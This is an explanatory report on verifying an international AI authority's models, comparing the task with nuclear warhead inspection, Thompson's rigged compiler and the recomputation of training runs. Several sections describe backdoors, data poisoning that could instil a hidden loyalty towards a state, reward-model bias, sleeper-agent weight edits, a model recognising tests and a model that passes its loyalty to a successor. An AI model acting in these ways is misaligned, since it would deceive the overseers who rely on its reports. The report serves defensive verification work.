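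Few countries could afford this alone. Smaller members could share a team that includes specialists from rival states, so that no government could keep a flaw to itself. But a joint team would be less able to keep its methods secret from the governments it was investigating. It might work better to have one shared team that tells all members how it audits and reports everything it finds, and a few national teams that keep their tools secret.

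## How nuclear inspectors check equipment they do not trust

Even with good auditors, an authority has to trust the computers they use to examine a model, and make sure that it keeps using the model they approved. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem for more than thirty years. A disarmament treaty might one day require a state to dismantle warheads while foreign inspectors check that the warheads are real. Whichever side supplies the measuring device, the other will suspect tampering.

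### Two reasons to distrust one device

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector can show much about what is inside a closed container. But a full reading would also reveal how much material a warhead contains and how it is arranged, which every nuclear weapon state keeps secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so a government could violate it by showing an inspector too much under another treaty.

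The inspected state, or host, needs proof that the device leaks no secrets, even when it breaks down. Specialists call this certification. The inspectors need proof that the device reports accurately, which is called authentication. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the US, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron point out that either is fairly easy on its own. Doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the device in private.

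If the host built the inspection device, it could make one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to", as the physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton University (2019). If the inspectors brought the device, the host would worry about a hidden transmitter or memory, understandably so given the American antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations.

The usual compromise is an information barrier. A detector takes a full reading inside a shielded enclosure, a computer in the enclosure compares the reading with limits that both sides have agreed on, and only a green or red light shows outside. This protects the host's secrets very well, but it leaves the inspectors with almost nothing to check.

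### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to study how the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. A device would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The three parties defined weapons-grade as less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. The device would measure gamma rays for the first two checks and count neutrons to help with the third.

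The Americans, the Russians and the agency could not easily agree on who should supply the device. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), if the agency had provided it, the Americans and Russians would have inspected it using methods they would not disclose. If they approved it, the agency would have had to check that they had not tampered with it. If they rejected it, they might not have given a reason, or even returned it. The three parties decided instead to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

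In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete, and no state has ever submitted material under the agreement the negotiators had drafted. But the laboratories kept working on a device known as the AVNG, which the US paid for and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built (Smith and Macarthur 2019, *AVNG*).

The AVNG had two modes. With a secret object inside, it showed only its indicator lights. With an unclassified sample of plutonium, it also displayed the full measurements, so observers could check its arithmetic. This check would prove little if the device could calculate correctly in one mode and give false results in the other, so the engineers used two computers. Only the control computer received the signal that identified the type of container, and the measuring computer did the same calculation every time. Data could pass from the measuring computer to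 the control computer but not back.

*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a three-day demonstration in June 2009. The American observers were not allowed near the device, so they sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed the work by telephone and watched a video recording each afternoon. To check that the recording was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, then looked for the wave in the video. Each morning they also handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the Russians measured next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container instead of the one that held the radioactive sources. The results matched their choices.

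These precautions made it hard to fake the film, but the observers still had to rely on what the camera showed. Thron and colleagues claim only that several layers of evidence raised the Americans' confidence. The IAEA would have had to authenticate the device again from scratch before using it.

Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in the secure mode but not in the open one, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes because the information barrier also hid the diagnostic information. An inspector would find it hard to tell such a fault from cheating.

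### Choosing a unit at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that would let each side have its private inspection.

1. Both sides design the device together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host builds or receives several identical units and certifies them all.
3. The inspectors choose one unit at random for use and at least one more to take home. The spares go into storage under both sides' seals.
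4. At home, the inspectors dismantle their unit and compare it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the unit chosen for use in the host's building.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host keeps control of the only unit that will measure a warhead, and the inspectors can take apart a different one. The host can't tell in advance which unit will be used for which purpose, so it can't prepare a sound unit for inspection and a rigged one for the warhead.

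Random selection works better when inspectors dismantle more units. Suppose there are ten units and the host has altered one. Dismantling one at random finds the alteration 10% of the time, and dismantling five finds it half the time. But the host benefits only if the inspectors pick the altered unit for use, which happens just 10% of the time. A host can improve those odds by altering more units, but then the inspectors are more likely to dismantle an altered one.

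| Units altered, out of ten | Inspectors dismantle one: host caught | Inspectors dismantle one: host cheats unnoticed | Inspectors dismantle five: host caught | Inspectors dismantle five: host cheats unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 23% | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, the altered units stay in storage and do no harm. If the host has altered just one unit, dismantling more units doesn't lower the chance that the altered one is used, because inspectors can't dismantle the unit they are using. But a host that tried this at every visit, with a fresh batch of ten and one unit dismantled each time, would have a 52% chance of being caught by the seventh visit. A government would accept that risk, for a 10% chance of success per visit, only if it wanted a false green light very badly.

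The table assumes that inspectors always recognise an alteration when they see one. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, stresses that inspectors must still look for alterations when units are chosen at random. Random choice lets them do this in their own laboratory, where they have time to take a device apart completely. The units also have to stay identical after the choice, so the inspectors must be able to show that nobody has touched either one. They would use seals that break visibly, tamper-evident cases and a continuous record of who had custody. This gets difficult when one of the units is a large machine deep inside the host's country.

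One approach is to build the device from small modules. One design used six identical slabs as neutron detectors, so inspectors could choose among slabs rather than whole machines. Modules that are too small, though, would be easy to lose track of. For both sides' sake, the design should have no unnecessary functions and no parts that only one side understands, and it should come with enough documentation for an outsider to build a copy.

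According to the 2012 paper, there was no known comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow on its own site, and the practicalities of random selection were poorly understood. The paper also assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement. A host will hesitate to abuse its position if it will be the inspector on the next visit, but a state that supplied an AI authority's system might never have to depend on equipment from the others.

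### An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007, the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without them worked on the problem together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that their device checks whether the proportion of plutonium-239 exceeds an agreed limit. Norway could not legally learn anything useful for making a weapon, so the two teams avoided such information throughout.

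The teams built the electronics from standard commercial parts. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that the software and most of the hardware plans are public. An earlier version detected cobalt-60, a stand-in that reveals no weapons secrets. In autumn 2012 the teams tried the plutonium version on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and two years later they tested an improved method on standard reference samples. It worked in the laboratory, but they were still considering how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

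The two countries also practised inspections under an invented treaty between "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and "Luvania", which did not. In 2010 Norwegians playing Luvania's inspectors visited a facility at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to a UK government presentation (2012).

A trustworthy device is not much use if inspectors don't understand the room it is in. On this visit, the hosts would not give the inspectors building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal on one would hold. They also could not rule out that the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a workable inspection strategy.

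### A detector built around an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser blame the deadlock on the electronics. Modern processors have billions of transistors, and nobody can rule out a hidden switch among them. The two researchers therefore built a detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

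They give two reasons for trusting such a chip. First, it is so weak that there is little room to hide anything in it. Second, an engineer in the 1970s is unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined, and people have studied the chip ever since without finding one.

The device compares an object with a reference warhead instead of checking separate properties. It records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then calculates χ² = Σ(*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)²/*Tᵢ*, where *Mᵢ* is the object's count in group *i* and *Tᵢ* is the reference's count. If the reference had 10,000 counts in a group and the object had 10,300, that group would add 9 to the total. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

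No warhead was available, so the reference was a small cobalt-60 source. The false object was the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby. In 150 measurements of each, the device separated the two completely. Each measurement would take two or three minutes at the radiation levels expected in a real inspection. The device's program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for one person to read in full.

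Their argument about age covers the processor better than the rest of the machine, because they had to design two extra circuit boards. One of these uses a bought-in power supply, though they say simpler parts could replace it. Manufacturers also still make the 6502, so inspectors would need to check that a given chip is old or matches the known design. The researchers planned to study X-ray microscopy for this check.

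None of these three devices has ever checked a warhead under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no widely accepted system existed after thirty years of research. Nuclear inspection has worked far better where the equipment did not have to handle weapons secrets. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking civilian nuclear material, counting missiles or detecting test explosions. For most IAEA inspections, the agency designs and authenticates its own equipment, and the host can then check it.

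### Chips, servers and the approved model

An authority's members would be in the inspectors' position towards a supplier and its home state. The techniques carry over unevenly.

| Technique | Chips and sealed servers | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint design** | Members could agree the design of a server and its case, but would have to buy the chips from very few companies | Rival states would have to train a model together, or watch somebody else train it |
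| **Simple, open parts** | Possible for seals, network links and recording devices | Impossible for a capable model, which needs billions of weights |
| **Random choice and dismantling** | Finds alterations to some of the units | Finds nothing, because all copies are the same |
| **Seals and custody** | Needed from the factory to the data centre | Mostly unnecessary for proving that nobody has changed a file |
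| **Tests with known samples** | The authority can compare a server's answers with those of another machine | A model may recognise the test |

Random selection would work for hardware much as it does for detectors. Suppose an authority buys 200 AI chips, ten of them altered in transit, and dismantles 20 at random. It has a 66% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one chip had been altered, the chance would fall to 10%. Dismantling 20 chips would also be expensive, since they cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The authority could also buy some chips through a dealer who didn't know who the customer was, so that nobody could prepare an altered batch for it.

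Checking that the approved model is the one in use also requires a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. Auditors would calculate the hash of the model they approved and give it to every member. Each time a server loaded the model, a protected part of its chip would calculate the hash again and sign the result with a secret key stored inside it. Members in their own capitals could then compare the two codes. If every member examined a copy of the model at home, matching hashes would also show that the supplier had not given some of them a cleaner version, as Crypto AG did with its cipher machines.

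Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related method in which the chip runs only code that both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. They expect simple versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use a different machine to sign false reports. The chip's maker, which installed the key, could presumably do the same, so this check depends on trusting the maker.

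The authority could also check the servers without relying on their chips' reports by rerunning some requests on a second machine and comparing the answers. It would have to fix the random numbers that language models use when they write and allow for small differences in output between types of chip. If a server used another model for one answer in a thousand, rerunning 100 random requests would catch it only about 10% of the time, and the authority would need to rerun about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. The authority should rerun every request used to prepare papers for a suspension vote, because these papers are few and important.

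### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

China and Nvidia have already argued publicly about certification. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden controls in the H20, an AI chip the American company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and switching them off remotely was mature. It told the company to explain itself and hand over documents.

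Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden way to access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that such features would help hackers, and that Nvidia's chips did not have them and should not have them.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and nobody is publicly known to have found such a control in an H20 since. But later reports made the general suspicion easier to understand. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers with advanced chips, to catch smugglers. These devices were not part of the chips. In December it reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. A chip may therefore reveal its location without a secret circuit, so Nvidia can be telling the truth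 about the H20 while the regulator is right that location tracking is possible.

Both sides had other motives. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and soon discouraged them from ordering the H20, while Nvidia wanted to keep selling it. A technical test that both accepted would have been better evidence than either side's statement. Random selection could not have provided one, because if Nvidia had built a control into the design, every H20 would contain it. The regulator would need to dismantle only one chip, but would then have to find the control. The H100, an Nvidia chip of the same generation, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. A control could also be in the software that Nvidia updates after the sale.

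This will make it harder for an authority to use chips as its own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that report their location. They also discuss secure processors that could limit which other chips a chip can connect to, inside a case that destroys the chip if opened. States would have to openly accept, in their own data centres, the kind of control that China accused Nvidia of hiding. Baker is fairly optimistic about this because states have accepted comparable intrusions in nuclear arms control, including disclosing the locations of their weapons bases. His optimism depends on years of preparation, including work on methods for inspecting chips without revealing their users' secrets.

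### Why identical copies defeat the method

Random selection works because an attacker may have altered some units and not others. The supplier of a disloyal model trains the loyalty into the weights once, and every server then runs the same file. If the authority set aside ten copies and dismantled nine, matching hashes would prove that the tenth was the same, including its loyalty. In the table's terms, all ten units are altered, so the inspectors would be certain to examine an altered unit, but they would catch the attacker only if they could recognise the alteration.

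An engineer can account for every part of a detector, so checking that it is sound is fairly easy, and the hard part is making sure nobody tampers with it afterwards. Tampering is easier to detect in an AI model, because auditors can use a hash to prove that a copy is exact. But checking the original for hidden loyalties is harder, because no auditor can account for every weight.

The AVNG's two computers suggest another approach. Its measuring computer could not work correctly only during tests, because it received no information about whether a test was under way. An authority could partly imitate this by removing names from its files and mixing invented cases with real ones. The imitation would be incomplete because a detector can measure a container without being told what it is for, while a model that drafts a memo on suspending the authority has to be told that somebody has proposed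 suspending it.

Kütt and Glaser's argument from age might transfer better. If a developer had published a model's weights before treaty negotiations began, and independent archives had recorded the hash at the time, nobody could have trained that model to sabotage a particular article or vote. It could still contain an older loyalty to a government or to its maker, and it would be weaker than the systems it had to help inspect. An authority could still have the older model read the papers on a suspension vote as well, and ask human staff to look into any point where it disagreed with the newer system.

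## Checking how a system was built

An authority can use a hash to confirm that its servers run the exact file its auditors approved, but the hash doesn't show how the supplier made that file. Auditors who examine only the finished weights may miss a hidden loyalty, so members would also want to check the data and training that produced them. Programmers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s.

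### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine instructions that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could have a function that its own source code didn't show.

Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a second password, known to him, whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But the compiler was written in C, the language it translated, so each version of the compiler translated the next one. Thompson therefore added another alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a compiler. He compiled the altered source code once, installed the result and restored the original source code. From then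 on, compiling the clean source code produced a compiler with both alterations, which still added his password to the login program.

Ken Thompson tried a rigged compiler on an experimental victim, who never noticed, according to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. The victim examined the machine instructions, but the compiler had also rigged the tool used to read them. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc spread in a similar way, by infecting copies of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled.

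Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write themselves, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. Relying on that trust is little help to an authority whose members distrust one another's engineers.

### Compiling twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation, describes a way to detect the attack. Suppose a supplier delivers a compiler, A, as a finished program with its source code, and says that A compiled itself from that source. A customer can check this with an unrelated compiler, T.

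1. The customer uses T to translate A's source code. The result is a new compiler, A1.
2. The customer uses A1 to translate A's source code again. The result is A2.
3. The customer compares A2 with the supplier's finished program, bit by bit.

A1 will differ from the supplier's program, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions. But if T is sound, A1 does what A's source code specifies, so it translates any program exactly as an unaltered A would. A2 should therefore be identical to the program an unaltered A would make from its own source code. If the supplier's program contains one of Thompson's alterations, A2 will differ from it.

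Wheeler formally proved that a match means the source code accurately represents the finished program. He tested the method on four compilers, including a large, widely used one and a small one he had deliberately corrupted.

The proof assumes that A always produces the same output from the same input, as most compilers do, and that T can translate A's source code. It also assumes that T is free of anything that would affect this translation, although T can be slow or even malicious in other ways. The customer chooses T, possibly years after the attack, so an attacker would need to have corrupted every compiler the customer might pick.

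A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to the programs it compiled that reported usage data. Wheeler says that his method typically couldn't detect something like this. Somebody still has to read the source code, but programmers do that routinely, unlike reading machine instructions.

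### What would count as source code for a model

Training turns data, code and random numbers into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. The random numbers set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A check like Wheeler's would test whether the declared data, code and random numbers produce the delivered weights.

Testing a finished model can't replace checking how it was built. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant some hidden functions that no practical test of the finished model will find.

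Thompson's second alteration also has a counterpart in AI, because a disloyal model could pass on its loyalty by writing training text for its successor. Wheeler's method of replacing the suspect compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results wouldn't work for training text, because two honest models asked to write the same report will write different reports. An authority could avoid the problem only by banning model-written text from the training data or by also checking how the model that wrote it was built.

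### Recomputing parts of a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and a report by Scher and Thiergart both consider letting another party rerun part of a declared training run to check whether a state is complying with a treaty. An authority could adapt the idea to its own model.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the data and the code and gives every member their hashes. This commits the developer without revealing the contents.
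2. The members draw the random numbers together.
3. During training, the developer saves a complete copy of the model's state at regular intervals, say 1,000 times, and immediately sends the members the hash of each copy.
4. After training, the members choose some of the 1,000 segments at random.
5. For each chosen segment, a second team loads the saved state from the start of the segment, checks its hash, runs the declared data through the declared code, and compares the result with the saved state at the end.
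6. The members check that the last saved state has the same hash as the delivered model.

The joint draw in step 2 matters because control over the random numbers alone can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for some kinds of model. Each member could hand in the hash of a secret number. Once all the hashes are in, the members reveal their numbers and add them up. The total is unpredictable as long as one member chose at random. A member who disliked the total could refuse to reveal its number, so the rules would have to cover refusals.

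The chance of catching a developer who departed from the declared training depends on how many segments it altered.

| Segments altered, out of 1,000 | Caught if members rerun 50 | Caught if members rerun 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 65% | 99% |
| 60 | 96% | more than 99.9% |

The first row is the worrying one, because a developer might be able to fit all of its tampering into one segment. The developer's best choice would be the last segment, since later training can remove a planted loyalty. Members should therefore rerun the end of the training in full and choose only the earlier segments at random. They could also measure how far the weights moved between saved states in every segment, and rerun any segment in which they moved unusually far. This takes much less computing than rerunning everything.

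### Why two honest runs differ

Wheeler's method needs an exact match, and two honest runs of the same training may not produce one. Chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and every result feeds into the next step, so small differences can grow. This is a reason to save the state often and keep the segments short.

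Engineers can make the software add numbers in a fixed order, which usually slows it down, and rerun the segments on the same type of chip. They could then require an exact match. But the check would be less independent, because anything the chip's maker had built in to interfere with the training could interfere in the same way with the rerun. Wheeler thinks it is better if the second compiler is for a different type of processor.

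If the members reran segments on another maker's chips, they would have to accept small differences in the results, and a dishonest developer could hide changes within that tolerance. If they tolerated a difference of 0.01% in the weights for each segment, a developer who pushed the weights that far in the same direction 1,000 times could change them by up to 10% in total and still pass every comparison. Rounding errors mostly point in random directions and largely cancel, so over 1,000 segments they would add up to about 0.3%. Members could look for deliberate changes by checking whether the differences in the segments they reran all pointed the same way. A sensible compromise would be to rerun most segments on identical chips, with an exact comparison, and a few on different chips.

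### Cost and secrecy

Suppose the authority's model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, the amount above which MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval. Rerunning 5% of the training would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations. With chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the members would need about 6,300 chips for three months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI chips as thousands of them for several months, so the check would itself be an activity that parties to a treaty would want to monitor.

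Storage would be a much smaller problem. If the model had a trillion weights, a complete saved state would take up around 12 terabytes, because common training methods store two running averages along with each weight. A thousand saved states would take up 12 petabytes, which would require many disks but cost little compared with the training run.

The second team would need the developer's data, code and saved weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, and call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides can physically guard, but they say engineers still have to build these. They add that someone might design code or data to fool a partial rerun, and that researchers still need to develop tests for this.

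Baker and colleagues include reruns in a larger scheme with six layers of checks. Some layers use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until substantial research has been done. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices an attacker has and how loyal those accomplices are.

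Checking how an authority's own model was trained would be easier than inspecting for a treaty, because treaty inspectors must also make sure that nobody is training a forbidden model in secret. A secret training run elsewhere can affect the authority's model only if its results get into the declared training, for example as model-written text or as the starting weights. If the members know where the text and the starting weights came from, they can ignore the rest of the world's data centres.

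### Data that looks harmless

If the developer hid a loyalty in the declared data, a rerun would reproduce it. Every segment would match, and the members would have proved only that the loyalty came from the data they had on file. Wheeler's method has the same limit, but his customers can read the source code to look for anything hidden there.

Nobody could read all of a large model's training data. If it contained 10 trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 330,000 years to finish. Reading a sample wouldn't help much. In the experiment that Kwon cites, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If auditors read a million documents chosen at random from 10 billion, they would have a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

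People checking the training data might also fail to recognise material planted to create a loyalty. Suppose the data included thousands of accounts of past inspections, some real and some invented, in which a country much like State A submits its records late and turns out to have an innocent reason. A reader could not object to any single account as false, but a model trained on all of them might learn to excuse State A's delays. It is unknown how many such documents this would take, and a crude attempt might have no effect or make the model lenient towards everyone.

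The later stages of training are harder to check in this way, because the record would also have to include the answers the model wrote during training, their scores and the reward model that produced those scores. A reward model that gave slightly higher scores to answers favourable to State A could create a loyalty even if each answer looked normal. Members would therefore have to examine the reward model as carefully as the model it trained.

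Even so, checking the process would make the data much more useful to auditors, who would otherwise have to trust the supplier's claim that the data was complete. If the reruns matched, the auditors would have good evidence that they were searching the data used to train the model. Text is also easier to search than weights, and a member without interpretability researchers could still supply people who know its language and its history with State A.

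Members could make the search easier by limiting the training data. They could use archives from before the treaty negotiations, record who contributed each collection, and let any member strike out a source. They could then train small models, leaving out one member's contribution each time, and give each model the matched case files about States A and B. If the leniency towards State A disappeared only when State A's contribution was missing, members would know to search that contribution. A small model might not be able to learn the loyalty, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the data is clean.

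### Comparing a model with its base

Suppliers often adapt an existing base model for a customer and then update it. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that anyone able to edit a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor with a very small change. Microsoft hadn't seen any attacker do this. It advised customers to compare every version of a model with its declared base before using it and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

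In principle, the auditors need only subtract the base model's weights from the new ones and see how much each group of weights changed. Ordinary further training changes most groups a little, whereas a planted edit of this kind changes a few groups by a lot. If nearly all the groups in a layer had changed by about 1% and three had changed by 60%, the auditors would start with those three.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, thought Microsoft didn't have enough evidence for its further suggestion that AI agents should audit models, because its article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". The underlying paper, *Lazarus, veni foras* (2026), reports a detector that caught 91% of edited models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. But the test covered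 only one family of edits, and the detector had no clean base model to compare against, so these rates don't measure how well the comparison that Microsoft recommends works.

Kirkwood also pointed out that a scanner that catches experimental edits might still miss an attacker who had designed around it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) supports his point. It describes an audit that looks for models whose safety refusals have been removed. The audit caught 53 of 57 such models but missed one that the researchers had trained to evade it.

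A loyalty instilled through ordinary further training would be harder to spot than an edit, because the changes would be spread out like those of any legitimate update. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute in London, reports a similar test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given the weights of two small language models as plain text and told that one of them was poisoned. It could read the files but not run any code. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison came from extra training at the end. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

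They also gave Astra pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model, so it could see the changes on their own. When one adapter made the model lie or run scams and the other gave it a harmless personality, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. When one adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than guessing. It picked the right one in 13 of 32 cases, and in 17 of 32 when it was allowed to reason for longer. Astra found no triggers in any of these tests.

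This was a three-day project with small models, and an auditor that could run programs on the weights would probably do better. But it suggests that comparing a model with its base can reveal a change long before anyone can say what the change does. For an authority, the comparison would be most useful against an intruder or a host that edited the stored weights. If the authority had the hash of the approved model, it would notice any edit without the comparison, and would need the comparison only to locate the edit.

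### A model that members train and a model that they buy

How much of this the members could do depends mainly on whether they were involved before the training started.

| What members could check | A model they train jointly | A model they buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | They agree on the sources and can search everything | They can search it only if the supplier gives them access |
| **Random numbers** | They draw them together | The supplier has usually chosen them already |
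| **Training run** | They rerun segments in a data centre that they all guard | They can rerun segments only if the supplier saved the states and the hashes |
| **Base model** | There is none if training starts from random weights | They can compare the two if they have both sets of weights |
| **Updates** | They can rerun each one in full | They can do the same if the contract gives them the data and the code |

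Joint training would still leave some gaps. In MacAskill's plan a contractor would build the model, so the members would be checking the work of a company in one member state. The training software might run to millions of lines, and members would have to read the parts that could affect the weights. They would also have to trust the compilers that translated it, which is Thompson's original problem. They could use Wheeler's method directly on the compilers if they had the source code and a suitable second compiler. They would still depend on the chipmakers, though sealed hardware would make it harder for anyone to tamper with the chips later.

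An authority that buys its system has far fewer options. If it can use the model only through the supplier's service, it can't check how the supplier made the model. It may also be unable to use tools that look for backdoors in a finished model. For example, a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model's files, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

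Asking for the training records after the fact would be better than nothing, but a supplier that hadn't handed over hashes at the time could edit the records first, for example by leaving out a few hundred documents. Rerunning parts of the training might catch this if it covered the right segments. An authority would do better to announce its requirements before suppliers train the models they intend to offer. Suppliers would then have to deposit hashes of their data, code and saved states during training, perhaps with an archive in another country. The burden would be small, since they could keep the contents secret until they won the contract. But this requirement would rule out any model that already existed, including the best ones on the market, so the authority might have to wait a year or more for its first system.

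A few developers already publish much of what a buyer would need to check how their models were built. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the training data, code and intermediate weights of its Olmo models. An authority could rerun parts of the training without asking permission. Olmo models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so they would be better suited to simple jobs such as sorting records than to judging whether a state had broken the treaty.

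A buyer could gain the most by checking updates. They usually take far less computing than the original training, so the authority could rerun them in full. If an update took a thousandth of the original 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 chips could repeat it in about 12 days. The authority would start from the version it had already approved, run the supplier's declared data through the declared code, and check that it got the same weights. It would then have to search only the data for that update, which might be small enough for people to read a large part of it. If the supplier released a new version every week, the authority would have to skip some updates or buy more chips. It could also refuse any update that it couldn't reproduce and keep using the previous version.

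## Buying from several suppliers

An authority that can't check how a supplier built its model could buy models from several suppliers and compare their answers. An attacker would then have to compromise more than one company. Forethought recommends using several providers for military AI, so that no single provider could enable a coup by subverting its own systems. It adds that this isn't enough if all the providers rely on AI from a single project, because that project could subvert everything they sell. It therefore wants the providers' AI to come from several projects.

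Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues also want governments to obtain their evaluation tools separately from the systems those tools evaluate. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

Both proposals work best if products from different companies fail independently, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in another more likely. Engineers have tested this assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s.

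### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Safety engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether the versions would fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

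Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 each got more than 99% of the cases right. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain all the faults that programs had in common.

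Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, using short programs written by mostly inexperienced students. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

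In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

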